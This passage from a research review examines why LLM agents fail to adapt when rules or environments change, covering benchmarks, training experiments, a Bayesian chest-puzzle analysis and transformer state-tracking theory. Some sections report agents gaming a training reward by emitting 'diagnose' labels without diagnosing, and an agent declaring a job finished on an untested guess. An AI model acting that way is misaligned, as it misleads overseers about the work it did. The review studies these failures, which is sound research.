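| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 70.3% | 67.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 33.8% | 50.6% | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 51.5% | 41.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 13.8% | 8.7% | 4.1% |

Leaving the evidence visible raised accuracy by 10.3 points on average, and removing the change raised it by 5.3. Without Qwen3.5-9B, the averages are 9.4 and 6.2, which are the figures in the paper's main discussion. Requiring more tests did not help. GPT-6 Luna tripled its test cases to 68 per episode, and its accuracy fell slightly. Wang, Lai and colleagues conclude that models use good evidence well but are bad at choosing tests that would produce it, though the researchers did not measure test quality directly.

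The 10.3-point gain supports this explanation less than it seems to, because some of it comes from restoring the agent's memory rather than correcting poor exploration. The evidence supplied was the agent's own record, which the standard test deletes but most agents in ordinary use would keep.

The extra evidence also did not help agents work out what had changed. With past orders visible, change recognition went from 47.6% to 44.4% for GPT-6 Sol and stayed at about 10% for GPT-6 Luna. If models revised well whenever they could see the evidence, these figures should have risen along with accuracy. Accuracy may have risen because the agents learned the rule better in general, or because they imitated past choices that had worked well.

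Giving a model evidence risks making it test less, as happened with Qwen3.8-27B, the only model that got worse. When it could see past orders, it cut its test cases from 42 to 17 per episode and almost never repeated an old one after the change. Half of its record came from a rule that no longer held, but it did little to check, and its change recognition fell from 25.9% to 13.9%.

GPT-6 Sol's run in the factory episode does not fit the third explanation. Before the change, a rising output trend called for a weaker response. Afterward, it called for a stronger one, and a forecast of machine downtime replaced the expected repair time as a factor. The agent then ran two test cases that were identical except for the output trend. When the trend rose from −1 to +1, the payoff of a stronger response, overtime, rose from −0.08 to 0.12, and the payoff of a milder one fell from 0.67 to 0.51. This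 was the right test and its results showed the new direction, but the agent still reported the old direction at the end of the episode, although it had correctly identified the new factor.

Across all eight models, agents registered 33.5% of the factors that were added or removed but only 10.8% of the reversals. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since a reversal counts only if the agent had the direction right both before and after. But reversals are also harder to register because the agent must give up a belief about a factor that still matters, not just learn about a new one. The second explanation accounts for that difficulty better than a failure to look does.

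### Assumptions that fail at the command line

AdaExploreBench changes a rule that the agent has been learning during the task. *When Successful Strategies Fail* alters the environment before the run starts, so it tests assumptions that the agent brings with it, such as that a standard program will behave in the standard way. In this study of terminal agents, a pipeline called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) breaks one assumption per task:

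1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times, and at least one attempt must succeed.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads these runs and lists what they relied on without the instructions guaranteeing it, for example that a folder accepts new files.
3. It alters the environment so that one of these assumptions is false. The instructions and the final tests stay the same.
4. The pipeline keeps the altered task only if the original solution now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight fresh attempts without cheating.

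In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background. Agents usually do this with the nohup command, which the altered environment blocks while leaving other methods open. In another, the agent has to count the log file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". The altered files store the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search returns zero matches.

The researchers tested seven models on 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. The table shows success rates on the largest collection, which has 140 pairs. The adaptation gap is the success rate in the original environment minus the success rate in the altered one.

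| Model | Original | Altered | Adaptation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |

On the other two collections, the average success rate fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Performance on the original tasks is a poor predictor of how well a model adapts. For example, GPT-5.4 mini beats Kimi 2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the original tasks but trails both by about 12 points on the altered ones.

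The assumptions all came from GPT-5.5's runs, but the other models relied on nearly the same ones. On all three collections, every model used the altered component in at least 90% of its runs. Task selection probably favours GPT-5.5, because the pipeline discards any task GPT-5.5 never solves.

More reasoning before each action helps some models. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4 mini's success on altered tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort (74.7%) and slightly worse at high effort (70.8%).

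### Noticing a problem without finding its cause

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 notice the change about equally often, so the difference between them reflects what they do afterward. A language model based on GPT-5.5 labelled how far each run got.

| Share of runs on altered tasks that... | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| recognized something unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
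| revised the method successfully | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

When GPT-5.5 recognizes a problem, it almost always finds the cause and a way around it. Most of its failures come from runs where it never treated the evidence as unexpected. Grok 4.20 fails to recognize the problem in about as many runs, but it then loses another 25 percentage points at diagnosis and 20 more before the end. It repeated a failed method at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5.

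The comparison is uneven because Grok 4.20 ran without reasoning and GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash also ran without reasoning and had the smallest adaptation gap, so a lack of reasoning does not by itself prevent a model from adapting. The labels also come from a model related to one of the two being compared. But the repeated commands and final success rates support the same conclusion, and the success rates do not depend on those labels.

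A run that begins well can still fail if the model misdiagnoses the problem. In one task, an agent had to repair pip, the program that installs Python packages. The alteration was a line in a settings file that stopped pip from searching for packages. In two runs, GPT-OSS-120B restored pip and found that pip still could not install anything. In one, the model inspected the settings, deleted the line and succeeded. In the other, it blamed the version of Python without testing that idea and declared the job finished.

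GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake with the log files. It noticed that the zeros were suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and concluded that the words were absent. The repeated search added almost no evidence, like the robot's second look from nearby. GPT-5.4 mini instead looked at the raw bytes in the file, recognized the encoding and got the right counts.

When they changed their method, all seven models succeeded more often if they had made a diagnosis first. GPT-5.5 succeeded 96% of the time with a diagnosis and 68% without one, and Grok 4.20 succeeded 64% of the time with a diagnosis and 20% without one. Both diagnosis and success may be more common on easier tasks, so this does not prove that diagnosing causes success.

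### What remains after the agent knows

To test how much of the adaptation gap comes from failing to find the change, the researchers stated the exact alteration in the task instructions, without advice on what to do about it. Success rose for every model, and disclosure recovered 71.7% of the gap on average (range 59.2% to 82.1%). The remaining gap suggests that finding the change is not the whole problem.

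The remaining 28% or so cannot come from a failure to find the change, because the agent has been told what changed. Some altered tasks are probably just harder. For example, working around a blocked command takes extra steps even when the agent expects the block.

The third explanation may not account for all of the recovered 71.7%. The agent is told about the alteration before it starts, so it never has to abandon a plan built on the false assumption. This would help an agent that is slow to abandon plans just as much as one that is bad at finding causes. Disclosing the alteration when the usual method first fails would distinguish between these explanations. If the agent still persisted with its old method, the second explanation would fit better.

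### Training agents to adapt

To find out whether practice with altered environments improves adaptation, the same study trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by trial and error on terminal tasks.

| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Adaptation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
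| Half ordinary tasks, half altered versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| The same, with every action labelled by purpose | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

Ordinary training mostly improved the model's performance on unaltered tasks, which widened the gap between those and altered tasks. Replacing half of the training tasks with altered ones more than doubled success on new altered tasks and barely reduced success on unaltered ones. The skill carried over only weakly to a harder set of tasks, where success on altered ones rose from 2.7% to 5.0%.

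In the last row, the model also had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This added about 8 points, which supports the idea that models are weak at diagnosis but can improve.

Rewarding the labels directly worked less well. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after a failure if it had followed that failure with a "diagnose" or "revise" label. The share of failures followed by such a label rose from 31.5% to 88.2%. But failed commands also rose, from 17.0% to 41.2% of all commands, and success on altered tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%. The model learned to produce the labels more often without getting better at finding causes.

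Another training method, ECHO, used only ordinary tasks but also had the model predict what the terminal would print. Success on altered tasks reached 26.3%, close to the result of training on altered tasks, but the gap stayed at 42.4 points because success on ordinary tasks rose even more. A model that better predicts the terminal's output may more easily notice unexpected output, but the study did not test this.

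### Useful evidence that agents pass over

Agents pass over unexpected help as well as bad news, such as an error or a lower payoff. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to see it, as a file in its working folder or as a command in a help page. They counted how often agents saw the solution and how often they opened or used it.

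On terminal tasks, the agents saw the solution in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of runs on everyday tasks, such as sending messages and managing calendars, GPT-OSS-120B saw a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". It called the command in 0.5% of runs.

Another language model read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each time they saw the solution, and found no case of an agent voicing suspicion that it was a trap. On software repair tasks, more than 96% of the runs that ignored the solution never mentioned it. Giving the file a name that told the agent to read it first made no difference. But an agent can have a reason that it does not write down, and a well-behaved one might avoid an answer key on principle.

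When the solution first appeared, the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B whether anything it had observed could be relevant. This reminder raised its use of the solution from 37% to 53%, which suggests that the model was not passing over the solution mainly on principle. In terminal runs where the model had seen the solution, it used it 18% of the time at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. Adding a dedicated file-editing tool made the agents less likely to use the solution, perhaps because they went straight to editing instead of looking around.

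Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability environmental curiosity. Nothing changes during their tasks, so the tasks do not test belief revision. An agent can also succeed without the planted file. The study does show that evidence can enter the context without affecting what the agent does next. The researchers tried to train environmental curiosity in three ways, including removing files during a run and restoring them later, but none increased use of the solution.

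*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, argues more broadly that current agents explore by varying random choices, without building a predictive model of their surroundings and improving it as they act. In AdaExploreBench, however, GPT-6 Sol tested far more when the rule changed and designed pairs of cases that differed in one factor, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of that claim.

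Studies of failed runs also find that agents seldom notice or use contrary evidence. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the error was in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed only after the researchers corrupted its instructions, context or tool results. In 27 of them, the agent never said that anything might be wrong.

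Both samples contain only failures, so they cannot show how often agents notice such evidence and recover. The first sample also supports the second explanation as much as the third, because an agent does not need to search for evidence that is already in the record.

### Correct beliefs and poor choices

An agent that finds the change and its cause still has to act on what it knows. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* measures how well models do this in simple repeated games. Two players choose action A or B at the same time, and the model can see the payoffs and every past move. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate.

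The researchers trained a simple probe to read that estimate from the model's internal activity just before it moved. They then calculated which action would have the highest payoff if the estimate were right, and compared its payoff with that of the model's own choices. Following the estimate would have produced a higher payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play.

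The size of that loss is weaker evidence about the models' beliefs than it appears. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of the games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In their example prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's action, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that picks A there has compared the payoffs wrongly, because B is better under any belief about the opponent. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without any written reasoning, and they favoured the letter A even when the researchers swapped the labels.

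Two further tests examined the link more directly. Shifting the models' internal activity towards a different belief about the opponent moved their choices in the expected direction in around 70% of these games, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed their choices much more, but did not consistently earn them more points.

The study also supports the second explanation. Early in a game, Llama 3.1 70B's internal beliefs changed by about the right amount after each of the opponent's moves. In later rounds they changed too little, even though every move was in the model's context, so it did not have to look for anything.

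Newer models act on their beliefs more reliably. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely disappears in games with two actions but returns in games with three. A terminal agent chooses among far more than three commands, so it may know exactly what has changed and still choose a poor workaround.

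## Fourth explanation: training teaches models to expect a stable world

The fourth explanation is that models rarely encounter rule changes during training, so they act as if rules almost never change. When a command that usually works fails, the cause may be temporary, in which case the agent should try again, or lasting, in which case it should try something else. Which is more likely depends on how often commands stop working for good. A model that assumes this almost never happens will treat each failure as temporary and repeat the command. It may be reasoning correctly from the evidence, with its starting expectation as the only error.

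Run and Ding argue that all training data carry an assumption about how long old evidence stays relevant. If nothing changes within the records a model learns from, the model learns that old evidence can always be trusted. Adding more kinds of task doesn't correct this if each record is consistent from start to finish. The model needs to see individual records in which something useful early on later becomes wrong and changing course improves the result.

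### Bad luck or a changed lock

Nobody outside the developers can say how often rules change in a commercial model's training data, so it is hard to judge whether the model's persistence in old beliefs is reasonable. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* by training small models from scratch on text they generated themselves.

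The text consists of puzzle games. In each game, one to three obstacles, such as a locked chest, block the exit of a room. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, a default such as a key and an alternative such as a hammer. In the normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so when the key fails, the player cannot tell from the message whether it failed by chance or the world has changed.

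Let v be the probability that the lock has changed. Before any failure, the odds of a changed lock are v/(1 − v). The key is certain to fail if the lock has changed and has a 0.2 chance of failing if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds by 1/0.2, or 5:

odds of a changed lock after k failures = v/(1 − v) × 5^k

The paper expresses the same rule as a probability, v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k). The lock's state doesn't change during a game, so v is the chance that the game starts in a changed world rather than a true hazard rate.

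If the player has one attempt left and believes with probability p that the lock has changed, the hammer wins with probability p and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − p). The hammer is the better choice when p is above 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44 (odds above 0.8). The table shows the odds, with the probability in brackets. The paper's main results are for v = 0.05 and v = 0.3.

| v | After 1 failure | After 2 failures | After 3 failures | Failures before switching |
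|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 (5%) | 0.25 (20%) | 1.26 (56%) | 3 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 (21%) | 1.32 (57%) | 6.58 (87%) | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 (36%) | 2.78 (74%) | 13.9 (93%) | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.14 (68%) | 10.7 (91%) | 53.6 (98%) | 1 |

A player who expects 1% of locks to have changed is right to try the key three times. If 10% have actually changed, that player looks stubborn, but the player's only mistake is using the wrong value of v.

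A low expectation of change can explain a few extra attempts, but not endless repetition unless v is exactly zero. Each failure multiplies the odds by five, so even a player who starts with v at one in a million should switch after nine failures. A low expectation also matters little when the evidence is clear. The household agent read that a knife was on the table and then went to look for one elsewhere, even though what it had read could not be put down to bad luck.

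### Copying the player

Each training text contained 9 million games played by a scripted player that calculates these probabilities. The player tries the default tool first and, after k failures, switches with a probability equal to its belief that the lock has changed. With v = 0.05, it picks the hammer 57% of the time after two failures, although always picking it at that point would win more often. The researchers trained a small GPT-type model with 10.7 million parameters on each text, showing it every game once.

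They varied three things:

- how many games included a given rule (900, 9,000 or 90,000)
- how often the rule changed
- how often the text showed a player switching in time

The trained models hedged almost exactly as the player did. For a rule that changed 5% of the time, they gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, close to the ideal beliefs of 21% and 57%. For a rule that changed 30% of the time, they gave the hammer 67% after one failure. As the fourth explanation predicts, models switched from the key to the hammer sooner if their training games had more changed locks. When a rule appeared in only 900 games, each failure changed the models' choices less.

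The models could have produced these results either by forming an expectation about locks or by copying the player's choices. The third setting distinguishes between these explanations. In its texts, locks changed just as often as before, but a second scripted player played most of the games and kept using the default tool until it had failed four times. Models trained on these texts seldom chose the hammer after two failures, so their choices followed the players' behavior rather than how often the locks changed. A model can therefore learn to be rigid from training data that contain plenty of change, if the people or programs in the data respond to it too late.

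### When trial and error helps

After this first training, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the choices from rewarded ones. The reward was 1 for leaving the room within four to seven moves and 0 otherwise. In models that had seen enough timely switches, reinforcement learning made the better choice more likely in every kind of decision, even though the key opens most chests and the training might therefore be expected to make models favor the key more.

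| Situation | Hammer's share before | Hammer's share after | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes 5% of the time, one failure | 22% | 10% | Key |
| Rule changes 5% of the time, two failures | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| Rule changes 30% of the time, one failure | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible play, so rewarding success does not by itself make a model rigid.

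But when players in the training text switched in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning even reduced the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half.

The training method, GRPO, explains why. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose four attempts face a changed chest, and one of them switches to the hammer and wins. It scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the other three score −0.25, and training shifts the model towards the hammer. If all four stay with the key, each gets a reward of 0 and a score of 0, so the model learns nothing from the failures. On normal chests, some attempts with the key win and others fail, so training on those groups keeps shifting the model towards the key.

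### Counting the groups that succeed

This reasoning yields a number that the researchers can calculate before reinforcement learning starts. If an attempt at a changed chest has probability q of switching in time and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N

Adding this up over all groups gives D, the expected number of successful groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted the following curve to 400 runs:

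chance that a run learns to switch = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

The chance is about one in ten when D is 10, one in two when D is 35, and nine in ten when D is 80. For example, suppose the study's usual budget of 102,400 attempts, with 5% of chests changed and a q of 0.02 for each of them.

| Attempts per group | Groups facing a changed chest | Expected successful groups | Chance of learning to switch |
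|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 99 | 96% |
| 16 | 320 | 88 | 93% |
| 64 | 80 | 58 | 76% |
| 256 | 20 | 20 | 25% |

Every row has the same number of attempts, but a second win in the same group adds little. The real runs followed this pattern. When the text showed a timely switch in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch in time with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

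Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested nine rules, each linking an obstacle to its default tool. In 138 of the 210 runs with rare switches, the model learned to switch on none of the rules. In 53 it learned to switch on all nine, and in only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool when the default fails. The researchers suggest that all the rules share one mechanism inside the model, but they did not examine the model's internals to check.

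A larger training budget can therefore overcome the limit on exploration. When timely switches occurred in only 1 of 232 decisions, four to eight times as many attempts allowed 15 of 20 runs to learn to switch, almost exactly the 15.1 that the curve predicted. By the same calculation, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the usual budget for an even chance of being learned. Showing the model the same problems repeatedly also works, because each showing gives some attempt a new chance to succeed. Restarting from the original model makes learning less likely. With the same total budget, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when training was continuous, compared with 3 of 10 when the researchers split it into eight restarts.

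The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups, while changing the model's size from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters made no detectable difference. In all 13 recipes, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems.

### Adding change to the training data

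If a lack of change in training causes rigidity, adding change should reduce it. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained to use tools for simple tasks such as looking up places. They call the usual premise of such training the "static world assumption".

One version of the model learned by imitating successful runs. When a tool's reply told it to use a different tool, it often treated the reply as a normal result and carried on with its plan. A version trained by reinforcement learning usually followed the instruction. When a tool returned nothing, both versions became less likely to try something else the longer they had trained.

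Lv and colleagues then replaced part of the imitation data with altered runs that showed the model how to respond when a tool misbehaved or had a new name. The first three result columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost compared with unaltered tasks. The last shows how often it correctly declined a task that no available tool could complete.

| Altered share of training runs | Familiar tool now forbidden | Reply redirects to another tool | Order of tools reversed | Declined impossible tasks |
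|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2% |
| 20% | 6.9 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 90.4% |
| 30% | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6% |
| 40% | 5.3 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 96.4% |

Training on a modest share of altered runs removed most of the loss, and raising that share from 30% to 40% brought no further gain. *When Successful Strategies Fail* also reports gains from training on altered terminal tasks.

However, what the model learned seems specific to the kind of change it was trained on. When the altered runs contained only unexpected tool replies, the loss from redirection fell to 3.2 points, but the model still lost 30.1 points on forbidden tools and 27.0 on reversed order, and it declined only 1.7% of impossible tasks. A model that had learned to expect change in general should have improved more evenly. In all four tests, the model can learn what is different from a description or a reply, so the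 results do not show how training affects its response to silent changes.

Training with random faults may teach models not to expect a stable world. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning while some users gave unclear instructions and some tools failed or returned incomplete or misleading results. Whenever a model succeeded almost as often with these disturbances as without them, they raised the share of disturbed attempts, up to half. On customer service and travel tasks with similar disturbances, the models scored between 1 and 7 percentage points higher than they did after the same kind of training without disturbances.

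Random faults are temporary, so trying again is often the right response. A model trained on many of them has good reason to retry for longer when a tool stops working permanently. In the chest puzzle, suppose a working key failed half of the time instead of a fifth. Each failure would then only double the odds that the lock had changed, and a player with v = 0.01 should try the key six times instead of three. To learn when to give up, a model needs training that includes both temporary faults and permanent changes, with rewards that depend on telling them apart.

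The range of tasks in training may also matter. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of a model on varied terminal tasks and another only on everyday app tasks, then tested both on app tasks with a planted solution. The narrowly trained copy completed more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% of runs against 6.3%). This is only indirect evidence about whether models expect change.

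### Do larger models expect stability?

The chest puzzles use a vocabulary of only 108 words, and the models trained on them are all tiny by current standards. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues therefore gave single decisions from the game to OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary training, after telling it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, the finished model switched 95% of the time when it weakly associated the tool with the obstacle, and 74% of the time when the association was strong. A strong association made it less likely to switch, as the fourth explanation predicts, although part of the difference was there before any failure.

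Both rates are high for a model that supposedly expects a stable world. By the odds above, a player should switch after one failure only if v is at least 0.14. OLMo may have expected frequent changes, or it may have given little weight to the statement about the 20%. In many text games, "Nothing happens" means that an action will never work, and training on such games could teach a model to move on at once. Whichever explanation is right, ordinary training did not make this model try the key too many times. The researchers could not apply reinforcement learning to it because it often gave invalid replies and won only 60% of normal games.

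*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gives some evidence for slow learning in larger models. It describes the models' repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs using a formula in which a learning rate sets how far each outcome moves an option's estimated value. The typical learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.33, so an outcome typically moved the estimate at most a third of the way toward the observed payoff. Slow learning suits a stable world, where old outcomes stay informative. But the models also picked the option with the higher estimate almost every time, which alone can make an agent look stubborn when the estimates are close.

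If models failed to revise their beliefs only because they expected a stable world, warning them about changes should help. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) found in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* that leading models kept choosing the old option for longer than people did, even though the task instructions said that the better option might change several times. The warning did not say how often the change would come, so the models could have believed it and still underestimated the frequency. A habit copied from training data might also persist despite an instruction that contradicts it.

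The design of the models does not seem to force this expectation on them. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a suitably trained transformer can adapt to changing payoffs at close to the best possible rate. Some current models also clearly respond to change. For example, GPT-6 Sol did extra testing after the rules changed in AdaExploreBench, which a model that treated the rules as fixed would have had no reason to do.

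The chest puzzle could test this explanation in a leading model if the instructions stated the 20% failure rate and the value of v. A model whose only fault is a wrong expectation should switch after three failures when told that 1% of locks have changed, and after two when told 10%. If it keeps trying the key well beyond that, the cause must be how it weighs the failures or a habit that stating the numbers doesn't change.

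## Fifth explanation: transformers keep no stored state that they overwrite

The fifth explanation is that models act on outdated beliefs because they have no stored state to overwrite. A program that tracks a guard keeps the guard's location in one variable. When the guard moves, the program overwrites "north" with "east", and the old value is gone. A transformer instead keeps everything it has read and works out the guard's location from that record each time it uses the location.

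By design, a transformer does not revise what it has computed for earlier text. It passes text through a fixed stack of layers, and in each layer every word draws on the words before it through attention. The next layer builds on the results. What the model computes for "the guard is in the north corridor" at step 3 depends only on the text up to that point, so it stays the same when a later line reports that the guard has moved. A transformer could still keep a running summary by storing an updated description of the whole scene alongside each new line, but only experiments can show whether real models do this.

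### A coin in five boxes

Suppose a coin passes through five boxes, A to E. The text can describe its route in two ways.

| Line | Naming the new box | Swapping boxes | The program's variable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The coin is in A | The coin is in A | A |
| 1 | Move the coin to C | Swap the contents of A and C | C |
| 2 | Move the coin to E | Swap the contents of C and E | E |
| 3 | Move the coin to B | Swap the contents of E and B | B |
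| 4 | Move the coin to D | Swap the contents of B and D | D |

If each line names the new box, a transformer can find the coin by looking up the last line about it, however many times the coin has moved. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a single layer can do this if all its attention goes to the best match. Ordinary attention leaves some weight on the older lines, which causes interference.

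The swaps are harder because the reader can't tell from the last line where the coin is without already knowing it was in B. The program handles this easily because it only checks whether each swap involves the coin's current box. A transformer that has to answer at once must combine all four swaps, but it can do so in pairs. One group of layers combines the first two swaps into a single rearrangement that moves the contents of A to E. The same layers combine the last two into one that moves the contents of E to D. The next group joins the results, so the coin goes from A to D. This takes two rounds for four swaps and ten for a thousand.

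### How many changes fit into a fixed number of layers

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain why a transformer with a fixed number of layers must eventually fail on the swaps. A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. Tracking arbitrary swaps among five or more objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a larger class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If the two classes differ, no transformer of fixed depth can track every sequence of swaps in one pass.

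Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. The argument also requires that the precision of the model's numbers grow only slowly with the length of the text. And it concerns perfect answers on sequences of any length, so it does not show that a model fails on short or typical ones.

For sequences of limited length, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate how many layers are enough. For n changes in a world with a fixed number of possible states, they construct a transformer that is always right and has

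4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. This gives 13 layers for the coin's four swaps. With 32 layers, as in a small Llama model, the formula allows 64 changes, and with the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B it allows about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.) The construction assumes that attention goes entirely to the best-matching words.

Small transformers trained on the task came fairly close to this. Merrill and Sabharwal trained models with 6 to 24 layers to track rearrangements of five objects and recorded the longest sequence on which each was at least 95% accurate. Their fitted line implies a maximum of about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Widening the layers helped much less, since each doubling added only about seven rearrangements.

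Writing out enough intermediate steps removes the limit. A model that writes "the coin is now in C" after the first swap can read that line when it handles the second, so each step is a short problem. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that transformers of fixed depth can solve the five-object problem with such steps but not without them, again assuming that the two classes differ. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough for this kind of tracking, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that a logarithmic number leaves the model within TC⁰. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no bound on its steps can carry out any computation that a computer can. These results concern what some setting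 of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting.

### What models do when they track something

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and examined how the models reached their answers. The models combined neighbouring stretches of the sequence, covering about twice as much with each further layer, as in the paired swaps above, and showed no sign of applying the rearrangements one at a time. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, a shortcut that ruled out half of the possible answers. Accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences, then dropped steeply.

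Models that read ordinary sentences seem to work out the current state only when the text calls for it. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether models keep a running summary as they read about seven boxes. The text lists what each box contains, reports objects going in, out and between boxes, and ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of CodeLlama-13B at that last word. Classifiers trained to identify which box each object was in, regardless of the box named in the final phrase, were right less than 30% of the time for objects in the text, where guessing gives about 12%. Those trained only to detect whether an object was in the named box were right almost 90% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

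So the model had computed the contents of the one box it needed. The researchers also tried the classifier at the end of the last operation, before the question, and it did no better there, though a simple classifier can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. They also didn't find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, as they would have if the model applied the changes one by one. The model appeared to gather all the relevant lines at once. Tang and colleagues suspect that their results differ from those for Li's models because their own sentences name the objects, which makes shortcuts possible.

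When CodeLlama reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it takes a shortcut and marks the jar as removed, mostly ignoring which box it was in. This causes errors that nobody had tested for, because the usual test has only one of each object. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of example that expose them. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out of its answer.

| Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
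|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and the text removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box, puts it in another and asks about the new box | 62% | 1% |

Of these examples, the peach is the closest to a moved object. CodeLlama loses track of the peach instead of leaving it in the old box, so its error is not a stale belief. The larger model almost never makes this error. Erasing the removal mark in a single layer restored the missing object in 66% of CodeLlama's failures on the hat and 73% on the pill, but only 24% on the peach, where the model also has to get the order of events right.

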